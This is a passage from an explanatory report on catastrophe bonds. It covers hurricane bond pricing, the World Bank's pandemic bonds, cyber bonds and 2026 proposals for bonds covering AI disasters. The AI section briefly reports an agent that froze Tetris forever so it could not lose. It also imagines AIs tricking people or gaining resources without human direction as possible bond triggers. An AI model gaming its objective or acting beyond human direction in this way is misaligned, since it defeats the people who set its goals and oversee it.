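The safest notes have the highest multiple, although all three cover the same insurer and the same storms. Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, explain this pattern with a formula that they fitted to bonds issued between 1998 and 2008. For hurricanes in the United States, they found

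spread = 3.33% + 2.40 × expected loss.

A bond with an expected loss of 1% would pay 5.73%, a multiple of 5.7, while one with an expected loss of 5% would pay 15.33%, a multiple of 3.1. The first multiple is higher because the fixed 3.33% is large relative to a small expected loss. Risk multiples are therefore a poor way to compare bonds with very different expected losses. Bodoff and Gan interpret the fixed 3.33% as the return investors require for putting their whole principal at risk, however unlikely the disaster. Palm Re would have paid 6.6% under this formula, but it pays 5%, which shows how cheap cover had become by 2026.

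If the expected loss were known exactly, investors might want only the fixed return plus $1 for each dollar of expected loss, but they received $2.40 per dollar. Bodoff and Gan suggest that the extra $1.40 pays for the possibility that the model is wrong. They also considered whether investors were charging for holding too many similar bonds, but the same pattern appears in bonds on less common risks, which help diversify a portfolio. Their explanation is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, because nobody can observe the true expected loss and compare it with the estimate.

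More recent prices fit it fairly well. Insurers selling their first bond in early 2026 paid a multiple 38% higher on average because they had no track record, according to Artemis. Spreads on bonds exposed to wildfire widened after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Artemis also reports high premiums on cyber bonds, which have uncertain models and little loss history. Yet investors, who had considered wildfire too hard to model, bought $750 million of a California wildfire bond in December 2025, three times as much as its sponsor had first planned to sell.

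Spreads would probably be higher still if catastrophe bonds tended to lose money when shares did. A pension fund with most of its money in shares will accept a lower return on an investment that is likely to hold its value in a crash. Hurricanes rarely start recessions, and catastrophe bonds stayed stable in April 2025, when American tariff announcements shook other markets. But a great earthquake in San Francisco could hurt both the bonds and shares. Investors also compare catastrophe bonds with other risky debt. *Modelling Catastrophe Bond Pricing* recounts a study of bonds issued from 1997 to 2012, in which Braun found that their prices moved with the market for junk bonds, the debt of companies with weak credit.

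### The size of the market and its losses so far

Investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds by late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. The total was about $26 billion at the end of 2016 and $61.3 billion at the end of 2025, after growing 24% that year. Sponsors issued a record $25.6 billion of bonds in 2025 and another $22 billion by late November 2026. The fund manager SCOR Investment Partners expects the market to pass $70 billion soon, according to *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026* (Willard, 2026).

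The average catastrophe bond deal in the second quarter of 2026 was $236 million, and the largest, for the insurer State Farm, was $1.5 billion. Bonds covering only American disasters made up 81% of that quarter's issuance. Catastrophe bonds belong to a wider group of investments in insurance risk, which reached $136 billion in 2025, according to data from the broker Aon in Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026).

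Investors had their worst period of the market's first twenty years in 2017, when Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck within weeks. The storms triggered 19 classes of notes and put as much as $1.4 billion at risk, or about 5% of the market at the end of 2016. Investors in some bonds lost all their principal. Many investors put in more money afterward because they expected spreads to jump, but Moody's found that spreads rose less in 2018 than investors had hoped. Hurricane Michael, Typhoon Jebi and California wildfires caused more losses that year.

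Swiss Re's index of catastrophe bonds gained 61% from 2021 to the end of 2025, and Hurricane Ian caused the only significant setback, according to Artemis' *Bid-heavy demand, tightening cat bond spreads persisted in secondary market*. The only hurricane bond that lost money in 2025 was a parametric bond that paid Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa. Jamaica sold another for $200 million in May 2026.

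These results are partly due to luck. At an expected loss of 2.39%, a market of $67.6 billion should lose about $1.6 billion a year on average, with losses well below that in most years and far above it in a few. The 2026 Atlantic hurricane season was the quietest since 1983.

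## Pandemic and cyber bonds: selling risks with little history

Hurricane modellers have more than 170 years of storm records. There are no comparable records for pandemics or very large cyberattacks, and both depend heavily on how people behave. Investors have still bought catastrophe bonds covering both. In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds to protect poor countries, and in 2023 insurers began selling cyber bonds.

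### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people, and much of the foreign aid came late. Delay was expensive. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the cost of an effective response at $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that, as Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The devil's in the detail*, recount. Donors are also unreliable. Fewer than half of those who pledge money after a disaster keep their promises, according to Erikson (2019), in *Global health futures?*

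Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, wanted money in place before the next outbreak. The Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), which in July 2017 bought three years of cover for the world's poorest countries. Investors put up $320 million through bonds and $105 million through swaps, contracts that passed on the same risk without a bond. Germany and Japan paid the premiums.

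The cover came in two classes. The table combines the terms from World Bank (2017) with the spreads and modelled losses from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*. The expected losses are those published when the sale began.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
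| Chance of a payout per year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Spread | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Risk multiple | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Class A, worth $275 million, mainly covered flu, and a coronavirus outbreak could release only 16.67% of it. No single disease could therefore release the whole $425 million. A coronavirus outbreak could release at most $195.84 million, made up of 16.67% of class A and all $150 million of class B.

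### A low price for an unfamiliar risk

The bonds were surprisingly cheap given how little anyone knew about the risk. If the swaps carried the same rates as the bonds, donors paid 6.9% × $275 million + 11.5% × $150 million, or $36.2 million a year. That matches the roughly $36 million that Mukesh Chawla, who ran the facility, cited in Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*. Replacing the rates with the expected losses gives an average payout of $21.4 million a year. Donors therefore paid $1.69 per dollar of expected payout, compared with the $3.65 per dollar that Florida Peninsula paid for its hurricane cover in 2026.

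The Bank first offered a spread of 12.25% to 13% on the class B bonds, but cut it to 11.5% because investors wanted far more of them than it had to sell. Specialist catastrophe funds already held a lot of hurricane risk, so a bond that lost money for a different reason made their portfolios safer. Pension funds bought 42% of the class B bonds.

Investors may also have thought a payout less likely than the model implied. The only modeller was AIR Worldwide, which had also produced the disputed tornado estimate for Mariah Re. If investors privately put the expected loss on class B at 4%, they were charging a multiple of 2.9. It is impossible to tell from the price whether they accepted AIR's estimate and charged little for the risk, or rejected it and charged a normal amount.

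Class B's one payout also did not show whether the estimated 9.44% annual chance was accurate. That estimate implied a 26% chance of at least one payout in three years, but a payout would have been unsurprising even if the true annual chance had been 5% or 20%.

### What had to happen before the bonds paid

The PEF was meant to send money before countries had added up their costs, so it used a parametric trigger based on WHO figures rather than an indemnity trigger. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the trigger's conditions for a coronavirus.

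| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Cases | A rolling total of at least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries that borrow from the World Bank |
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Confirmation | Confirmed cases make up more than 20% of all cases |
| Spread | More than one country has at least 20 deaths |
| Growth | Cases in borrower countries are growing exponentially |

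All the conditions had to be met at once. Class A paid out only if the outbreak was also more severe, with 2,500 deaths, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. For Ebola, the payout rose to $45 million at 250 deaths, $90 million at 750 and $150 million at 2,500, again subject to rules on spread and growth.

Extra conditions make a bond cheaper by making it pay less often. In an invented example, an outbreak passes the death threshold in 12% of years. In 80% of those years it also kills enough people in a second country, and in 80% of the years that remain it is still growing when the modeller tests it. The chance of a payout is then

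0.12 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 7.7%.

If every payout takes all the principal and investors charge 1.5 times the expected loss, the bond's spread is 11.5%. Without the rules on the outbreak's spread and growth, it would be 18%, and $150 million of cover would cost $27 million a year instead of $17.3 million. But the cheaper bond leaves the countries it covers with basis risk, because it pays nothing in 36% of the outbreaks that pass the death threshold.

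The economist Olga Jonas, who worked at the World Bank for more than three decades, thinks the Bank made this trade deliberately. She wrote in *Nature* that making the bonds attractive meant "designing them to reduce the probability of payout" (quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*). Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, agrees that the growth rule probably cut the premium, but doubts that investors asked for it. The rule was new, and investors have reason to charge more for a trigger that is hard to understand.

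### Ebola in the Congo, 2018 to 2020

An Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. By December it had killed more than 250 people, enough to release the first $45 million if the bonds had not also required 20 deaths in a second country. The disease reached Uganda in June 2019, when almost 1,400 people had already died, but few of the deaths were in Uganda. The bonds paid nothing for the outbreak, which eventually killed almost 2,300 people.

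The rule on spread could produce perverse results. An outbreak that killed 230 people in one country and 20 in its neighbour could qualify, but one that killed 2,300 in a single country could not. The rule also relied on accurate death counts from countries with weak health systems. Tacheva and colleagues note that Uganda may have undercounted its deaths.

Chawla replied that the facility was operating as designed. The bonds were for epidemics that crossed borders. The PEF also had a "cash window" of donors' money that a committee could release at its discretion, which paid $50 million toward this outbreak and $11.4 million toward an earlier one in the Congo. This is a fair account of the contract, but Kim had told an audience in 2017 that "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash" ready to go out, whereas the bonds could not pay until the 250th death.

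### Covid-19

Under the bonds' terms, the Covid-19 outbreak began on December 31, 2019, so the 12-week wait ended on March 24, 2020. Iran reported its 26th death on February 27, which suggested that a second country would soon meet the test. By March 2, about three weeks before the wait ended, some dealers were seeking bids as low as 5 cents on the dollar for class B and 75 to 80 cents for class A. At 5 cents, they were treating a total loss on class B as almost certain.

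The growth rule then delayed payment further. AIR measured growth by comparing one week's cases with the next week's, and published the result three days later. On April 9 it reported that cases were not growing fast enough. According to Artemis, this was probably because China counted as a borrower country and its outbreak was shrinking. In its next report, dated April 16, AIR found that growth had turned positive in the week starting March 31. The bonds then paid, more than five weeks after the WHO called Covid-19 a pandemic and more than six weeks after traders had almost written off class B.

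The payout was the full $195.84 million, with $132.5 million from the bonds and $63.3 million from the swaps. On April 27 the PEF divided it among 64 countries, which received $1 million to $15 million each, about $3 million on average. Countries waited until mid-May for the first money, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020). The last transfers went out by the end of September.

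The World Bank argues that the money came early for the poorest countries, which had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the bonds paid. Meenan answers that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a severe crisis had been clear for some time. Meenan also warns that if countries had reported new cases in a slightly different pattern, the growth rule might have blocked the payment even though the pandemic was just as bad.

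### Whether the bonds were worth buying

Jonas calculated in 2019 that the PEF had cost more than it had brought in. That changed in 2020, when it paid out $88.6 million more than the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums. This was partly luck, since AIR's figures implied an average payout of only $64 million over three years. Donors should have expected to pay about $43 million more than they received, as buyers of insurance usually do.

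Insurance at that price makes sense for a buyer that could not cope with the loss alone. Jonas argues the World Bank was not such a buyer because it already had billions in emergency funds and could borrow cheaply. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, compared the purchase to "me insuring my toaster" (quoted in Alloway, 2020, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*). The Bank planned to spend $160 billion on Covid-19 over 15 months, more than 800 times the payout. Kim defended the facility by saying it held the most money the Bank could raise at the time.

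Erikson asks whether it is moral for investors to profit from a disease that governments have failed to prepare for. The bondholders as a group lost more in principal ($132.5 million) than they received in interest ($96 million), although those who held only class A did well. The objection is stronger for the Ebola outbreak, when donors' aid money paid the interest while the investors' principal stayed in the account.

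The reinsurers that helped design the bonds defend the general idea more convincingly than these particular bonds. Ivo Menzinger of Swiss Re supports "a rules-based pre-financing instrument" and expects a second attempt to work better. A rule agreed in advance means a government doesn't have to raise money during an emergency. The cover ended in July 2020, and the World Bank did not make a second attempt.

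A second sale would have been harder because investors had learned that pandemic bonds, unlike most hurricane bonds, can lose money when shares do. The PEF's bonds fell in value in the same weeks as almost everything else their holders owned. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum, one of the original investors, told Alloway that the fund would probably have bought a new series if it had excluded Covid-19. The Bank could therefore have bought more pandemic cover in 2020, but only against other pandemics.

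### Simpler triggers and their costs

A trigger could instead depend on an official declaration. The vaccine alliance Gavi has a First Response Fund that releases money when the WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern. The WHO declared one for Covid-19 on January 30, 2020, so a bond with this trigger would have paid 11 weeks earlier than the PEF did. It would also have paid for the Congo, where the WHO declared an emergency in July 2019.

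But investors would then depend on a committee's judgment. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, cite research that found the WHO's committees have applied their criteria inconsistently. Officials might also hesitate to make a declaration that cost investors hundreds of millions of dollars, or rush to make one that brought money to poor countries. Investors would probably charge for both possibilities.

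Other designs have different weaknesses. An African Union insurer's policy for Senegal pays out for Ebola once laboratories confirm enough cases. This is simple and fast, but case counts are least reliable at the start of an outbreak. Munich Re sells companies epidemic cover that requires proof of loss, which keeps the payout close to the actual damage but makes claims slow to assess. Madhav and colleagues conclude that the right trigger depends on what the money is for. The PEF promised money to contain outbreaks early but used a trigger better suited to helping countries after a disease had spread.

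That mistake would be easy to repeat with any new kind of disaster. Designers can check a proposed trigger by running it against past events and near misses and asking whether the buyer would accept each result. The PEF's designers could test theirs against the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which spread across several countries. A trigger that suited that outbreak still failed in the next large one, which stayed almost entirely in one country.

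### Cyber bonds since 2023

Insurers and reinsurers that have sold cyber policies sponsor cyber bonds to protect themselves against accumulation risk, since one piece of malware could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Most can use an indemnity trigger because, unlike the PEF, they need money to pay claims and will know what the claims are.

Beazley, a London insurer, privately sold the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, and larger deals followed. The $45 million bond would pay if a single cyber event cost Beazley more than $300 million.

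| Sponsor | Bond | Year sold | Size | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beazley | Cairney | 2023 | $45 million | Sponsor's losses |
| AXIS | Long Walk Re | 2023 | $75 million | Sponsor's losses |
| Beazley | PoleStar Re | 2023 | $140 million | Sponsor's losses |
| Chubb | East Lane Re | 2023 | $150 million | Sponsor's losses |
| Swiss Re | Matterhorn Re | 2023 | $50 million | Losses across the insurance industry |
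| Hannover Re | Cumulus Re | 2023 | $13.75 million | Length of a cloud-computing outage |
| Beazley | PoleStar Re | 2024 | $160 million | Sponsor's losses |
| Beazley | PoleStar Re | 2024 | $210 million | Sponsor's losses |

AXIS was the first to sell a cyber catastrophe bond under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets large institutions resell securities to one another without public registration. Investors received 9.75% a year above the return on the collateral, according to Insurance Journal (2023), which cost AXIS about $7.3 million a year for two years of cover. Demand was strong enough for AXIS to lower the rate it offered during the sale.

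The expected loss determines whether 9.75% was expensive, and it is much less certain for cyber risk than for hurricanes. In the last quarter of 2023, the spread on new catastrophe bonds averaged 3.68 times the expected loss. At that multiple, a 9.75% spread would correspond to an expected loss of 2.65%. If the true expected loss were 1%, AXIS would be paying nearly ten times the expected loss for its cover. If it were 5%, investors would be earning less than twice the expected loss on a risk that nobody had sold publicly before. The modelling firm CyberCube supplied the analysis but had no cyber catastrophe of the right size to check it against.

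Investors dealt with this uncertainty partly through the design of the bonds. The Geneva Association (2024), an insurance industry research body, interviewed people in the market and found that investors generally wanted exposure only to extreme but rare events. Most of the bonds therefore pay only when one event costs more than a high threshold. Investors in these bonds need to know how likely one enormous attack is, rather than how many ordinary ransomware attacks will happen next year, but there is even less evidence about enormous attacks than about ordinary ones.

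Swiss Re's bond shows how high the threshold can be. Its trigger starts at $9 billion of insured losses across the industry and reaches its limit at $11.5 billion, according to Artemis. If the payout rises in proportion between those points, a $10 billion loss would release

$50 million × (10 − 9) ÷ (11.5 − 9) = $20 million.

War exclusions may remove some of the worst attacks from this cover. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Many of the claims were made under property policies that did not mention cyberattacks. Leung and colleagues recount that Lloyd's of London responded by making insurers state whether their property policies covered such attacks. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has also required separate cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability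 to function.

An indemnity bond pays only for claims that the sponsor has to pay, so it doesn't cover losses that the sponsor's policies exclude. But proving who was responsible for a cyberattack is difficult. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, and its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war. American courts rejected that argument, and the last insurers settled in 2024, more than six years after the attack. A similar dispute could leave bond investors unsure for years whether they would get their principal back.

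### The CrowdStrike outage

The first serious test of cyber bonds came on July 19, 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No cyber bond lost principal, and investors were still willing to buy them two months later, when Beazley sold its $210 million bond, the largest so far.

CyberCube estimated at the time that insurers would lose between $400 million and $1.5 billion. The higher figure is a sixth of the $9 billion at which Swiss Re's bond would start to pay. Afroze's figure of $10 billion for the total damage is above that threshold, but the trigger is based on insured losses, and much of the damage fell on businesses without cyber insurance. Many policies also pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, and some companies had restored their systems by then.

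The CrowdStrike outage showed that a single fault can reach millions of computers in minutes, which supports the models' basic assumption. It gave little information about how often a loss ten times as large might occur, so the outcome does not prove that the models work. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, and nobody was trying to make the damage worse. An attacker who used the same route to destroy data could have caused much larger losses.

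### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. *Claude Mythos, silent AI and the insurance industry's next inflection point* (Healy, McCoy and Hopkins, 2026) reports that finance ministers, central bankers and regulators discussed it urgently at International Monetary Fund meetings that month. The chief executive of the insurer Arch said that Mythos might not threaten cyber insurance as a product but could make losses much faster, larger and more systemic (*Anthropic's Mythos a 'real, current threat' to the cyber market*, Intelligent Insurer, 2026). In May the rating agency S&P called it a bellwether for cyber insurance.

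The investment manager Man Group was calmer, arguing in July that existing cyber bonds should be well protected when such models become widely available, because the bonds cover single events and have high attachment points (Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). Man Group runs a catastrophe bond fund and has promoted cyber as a possible "third peak peril" for the market, so it has an interest in reassuring investors, but its argument still deserves an answer.

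The argument works if AI mainly produces more attacks of the usual kind. Suppose an insurer has a bond with the terms of Beazley's first deal, which pays when one event costs more than $300 million. Criminals with AI tools carry out 20 unrelated attacks on its customers, costing it $50 million each. The insurer loses $1 billion, but no single attack costs more than $300 million, so the bond pays the insurer nothing and investors lose nothing.

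A high attachment point protects investors only while losses above it remain rare, so it works much less well if AI makes the largest attacks more likely. A model that finds a flaw in a widely used operating system could let an attacker hit thousands of companies in one campaign. If the contract treats that campaign as one event, the same $1 billion loss takes all the investors' principal. If several criminal groups exploit the flaw in different weeks, the insurer and its investors may disagree about how many events there were.

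Cyber risk can also change substantially during a bond's life, whereas the chance of a hurricane changes little. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would increase 64-fold during a two-year bond like AXIS's. The risk of a catastrophic attack would not rise in proportion, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. But an expected loss calculated when the bond is sold could be badly out of date before it matures. Investors can protect themselves by buying shorter bonds, but sponsors would then have to renew their cover just when prices had jumped.

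### Why the cyber bond market is still so small

Sponsors sold about $880 million of cyber bonds in 2023 and 2024, including two further small private deals by Beazley. Insurers collected an estimated $15.3 billion in cyber premiums in 2024, according to Man Group's figures in Artemis. Even if policies cost 10% of their limits on average, which is probably too high, those premiums would buy $153 billion of cover, and the bonds would support less than 0.6% of it.

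Investor demand largely limits cyber bonds to the rare, extreme part of the risk. Most cyber claims come from smaller attacks, which insurers and ordinary reinsurers have to bear. Full collateral also ties up more capital than reinsurance does, so a sponsor has little reason to sell a bond while reinsurers still offer enough cover at a reasonable price.

Investors also want to be able to sell their holdings. *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital for cyber re/insurance* examines how much this matters, using interviews with nearly half of the market for investments in insurance risk from shortly before the first cyber bonds appeared. The Geneva Association has since found a shift toward tradable deals, especially those under Rule 144A. Being able to sell is most valuable when a risk changes quickly, as it did after the Mythos announcement. But the pandemic bonds were also tradable,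 and by March 2020 holders could sell class B only for a few cents on the dollar.

Man Group expects faster growth, partly because it forecasts that cyber premiums will more than double by 2030 and regards cyber risk as unrelated to other insured disasters. A hurricane does not make a cyberattack more likely, but an attack that shut down banks, payment systems or a large cloud provider could send share prices down in the same week, as Covid-19 did. Investors who had bought cyber bonds to diversify would probably then ask for a much higher spread before buying again.

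## Proposed catastrophe bonds for AI

By June 2026 nobody had sold a catastrophe bond covering AI losses, which Leung and colleagues attribute to the lack of an accepted trigger. Cyber bonds are the closest existing market, and Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reports that no sponsor had sold one under Rule 144A in 2026 by early September. Evans blames wider conditions in the insurance and reinsurance markets and treats AI as a future risk. Two proposals from 2026 would have AI developers themselves sell catastrophe bonds covering AI losses.

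### A coupon that depends on a safety grade

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposes that frontier developers sponsor bonds against a defined set of AI disasters. Gabriel Weil is a law professor. Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk (AI Frontiers, *Daniel Reti*). Reti has a commercial interest in the proposal because it would create demand for such measurements.

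The money would move much as it does in a hurricane bond, with the developer paying the coupon. Unlike an insurer facing hurricanes, a developer can make the harm less likely by making its models safer. Reti and Weil therefore want each developer to pay a base rate plus a surcharge that changes with its safety practices.

The surcharge would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent grade similar to a credit rating. An industry consortium or a standards authority could compile it from the work of organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which have developed tests for dangerous abilities in models. Developers would have to publish measures of their risk and admit outside auditors, because investors would otherwise have to guess how risky each developer was. In an invented example, a developer buys $100 million of cover at a base rate of 8%, plus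 a surcharge of 2% for the best grade or 6% for the worst. It would pay $10 million a year with the best grade and $14 million with the worst.

Some developers might buy this cover voluntarily, since families have already sued developers over suicides and psychosis that the families blame on chatbots. Reti and Weil also suggest that regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of cover as a condition of their licence. Such a rule would probably be needed for the largest harms, because a developer that couldn't pay the damages anyway has little reason to insure against them.

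A disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably also lower AI share prices, which makes the bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds to anyone who owns shares. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of AI bonds and sells short $100 million of AI shares, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If a disaster wipes out the bonds and halves the share price, the fund recovers $50 million of its loss. But if there is no disaster and the shares rise 20% in a year, the fund loses $20 million on them, more than it would earn from even a 14% coupon.

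### What $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6. They calculate the coupon by adding the expected loss to the multiple times the expected loss:

2% + 4 × 2% = 10%

2% + 6 × 2% = 14%

The standard risk multiple is the whole spread divided by the expected loss, which gives multiples of 5 and 7 for these coupons. Reti and Weil compare their own multiples of 4 to 6 with historical multiples of roughly 2 to 5. The historical multiples use the standard definition, so the proposed bond would be more expensive than the comparison suggests.

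They guess that each of five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) might pay about $10 million a year, since such companies already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. The total of $50 million would then support the following cover:

$50 million ÷ 0.14 = $357 million

$50 million ÷ 0.10 = $500 million

With the standard definition, multiples of 4 to 6 would give coupons of 8% to 12% and cover of $417 million to $625 million. The amount of cover depends mostly on the guess of $10 million, which is unrelated to the size of a possible disaster. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and investors gained confidence. At the same coupons, the five developers would together pay $420 million to $500 million a year, or $84 million to $100 million each.

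Catastrophe bond investors have enough money for the smaller sum of $500 million. According to Artemis, they bought more than $11.3 billion of bonds in 48 deals in the second quarter of 2026, so $500 million would be about two average deals. A coupon of 10% to 14% would be five to seven times the assumed expected loss of 2%, more than twice the average multiple on new bonds that quarter. It would cover investors' average losses even if the true expected loss were as high as the coupon. Reti and Weil give no model or data for the 2%. They would treat a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices as a sign that the risk was higher than developers had assumed, but investors might also stay away because they did not trust the trigger.

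In the proposal's calculations, five developers share one pool of collateral. If one caused a large disaster in the first month, the losses could use up the cover that the other four had paid for.

### Letting developers choose what their bonds cover

In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) focus on the "rogue" behaviour of today's systems rather than existential threats. They define this as a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that causes harm or seriously misleads people. In one of their examples, an agent playing Tetris froze the game forever so that it could not lose. In another, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay a man about $4,000 after its Gemini model wrongly identified him as the owner of a betting site. A bond would be cumbersome for paying claims of that size one at a time, so it would have to cover many of them together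 or much more serious harm.

The bond would turn the developer's liability for such behaviour into a security that investors can buy. Their principal would stay in escrow and go directly to victims after a trigger event. Each developer would define its trigger before the sale, because outsiders cannot list in advance everything an opaque system might do. Independent auditors would rate the developer and its chosen trigger, and investors would use the rating to decide what yield to demand.

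Papyshev and colleagues support the idea with a small economic model. An investor chooses between a safe asset, which returns r for each dollar, and the bond, which returns R if nothing goes wrong. The system's impact on the world is Z, which can be good or bad, and the bond loses all its principal if Z is at or below a negative threshold, τ. Investors believe that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and a width that depends on s. The chance of a payout is then

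p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

In a competitive market, R settles at the level that makes the bond and the safe asset equally attractive. If a measures the investor's dislike of risk, the model's assumptions give

R − r = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p × e^(ar))].

The table uses invented numbers, with r = 1.04 and a = 2.

| Case | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | Extra return over the safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
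| Original system | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Safer system | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Less predictable system | 0 | 1.25 | −4 | 3.9% | 16.8% |
| Original system, more extreme trigger | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 2.4% |

A developer pays a lower yield if investors expect its system to do more good or are more certain how it will behave. Papyshev and colleagues conclude that disclosure could lower the yield even if the system did not change. With these numbers, investors who put the chance of a payout above 12.5% would not buy the bond at any yield.

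The last row shows that a developer can save exactly as much by choosing a trigger so extreme that the bond rarely pays as by making its system safer. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand higher yields for narrow or lenient triggers. But investors lose money when a bond pays, so they should accept a lower yield for a narrow trigger, just as the extra conditions in the World Bank's pandemic bonds lowered the premium. A regulator, or someone else acting for victims, would have to set minimum terms.

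The model also leaves out the developer's own decision. It shows what yield investors would demand, but not how much a developer would spend on safety to reduce it. A high yield would raise only the price of the cover, not the cost of borrowing money for chips, because the bond's principal stays in escrow. A developer that disliked the price could decline to sell a bond unless the law required one.

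### Writing a trigger for an attack on the power grid

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to break into the control systems of several power companies, and 10 million people lose electricity for four days. The agent runs on a model from developer E, which has sponsored a $500 million bond. Reti and Weil suggest three kinds of trigger, which a contract might word as follows.

| Trigger | Possible wording |
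|---|---|
| Court decision | Courts order E to pay more than $1 billion for damage from one power cut |
| Measured event | At least 1 million customers lose power for 72 hours because of E's model |
| Industry losses | Insured losses caused by AI exceed $5 billion in one year |

A court decision would tie the payout to what E legally owes, but it could come long after the bond was due to end. Investors in a liability bond have already had to wait past its due date. In 2005, Oil Casualty Insurance, a mutual covering the liabilities of oil and gas companies, sponsored a $405 million bond (Artemis, *Avalon Re Ltd*). Hurricane Katrina then damaged a member's storage tank, and the resulting oil spill cost the mutual the full limit of its policy (Claims Journal, 2006). A steam pipe explosion later led to another downgrade of the riskiest notes. Investors were due to be repaid in June 2008, but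 the contract allowed up to eight three-month extensions (Artemis). The mutual extended two classes of notes until at least September 2009 (Insurance Insider ILS, *OCIL extends Avalon Re again, confirms no asbestos claims*). A mutual of AI developers that sponsored a similar bond would also face unsettled questions about who is liable.

Most large cases settle, as the *Dali* case did. If E's bond paid only after a judgment, E would lose its cover by settling, so it would have a reason to fight its victims in court. If settlements counted too, E could use them to reach the trigger. Suppose the bond releases all $500 million once E's costs reach $1 billion, and E has already agreed to pay $950 million. E could then release the full $500 million by offering victims another $50 million. Medina and Wei (2026), in *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk*, show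 that a payout that rises gradually with the loss removes the moral hazard that such a jump creates. If the bond instead paid half of E's costs between $500 million and $1.5 billion, another $50 million of settlements would release only $25 million.

Power companies can quickly count the customers without power, so the measured event looks simpler, but a storm can cause the same power cut. The contract therefore needs the words "because of E's model", and checking that condition requires an investigation. The attackers might have used several models or a stolen copy of one. Readers of the proposal on AI Frontiers also asked what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, if a person helped willingly, or if systems from several developers worked together. E would hold much of the evidence, including the model itself. It might resist an investigation, because proof that its model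 was responsible would release $500 million but could expose it to billions in claims.

If investigators couldn't attribute every attack, the bond's price would also understate the chance of one. Suppose they can trace half of all such attacks to an AI system before the contract's deadline, and can link 60% of those to a particular developer. The bond would then pay out after only 30% of the attacks it was meant to cover (0.5 × 0.6). If every payout took the whole principal, an expected annual loss of 2% would imply a 6.7% chance of an attack each year (2% ÷ 0.3).

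E could avoid the investigation by sponsoring a bond that paid out after any power cut of that size. But storms would trigger it too, and its price would reveal little about E's models. Reti and Weil's example of a measurable event is an AI that gains access to resources above a set amount without human direction. That might happen without hurting anyone, and it might not happen in this attack, which people directed. People can also cause a measured event on purpose. An attacker who had bet against E's shares or bonds could profit by keeping the power off until the 72nd hour.

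With an industry-loss trigger, nobody would have to identify the developer responsible, but somebody would still have to decide which losses AI caused. The dispute over Mariah Re was about how a modelling firm applied the category "metropolitan" to one storm, and "caused by AI" is harder to define. AI exclusions in insurance policies would also distort the measured loss. Suppose the attack causes $20 billion of damage and would normally produce $6 billion of insurance claims. If exclusions remove a third of those claims, the insured loss is $4 billion, and a bond with a $5 billion trigger pays nothing. In another year, thousands of unrelated deepfake frauds might add up to $5 billion and trigger the bond without any catastrophe. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an industry-wide trigger could also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because it spreads the cost of one developer's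 failure across the others.

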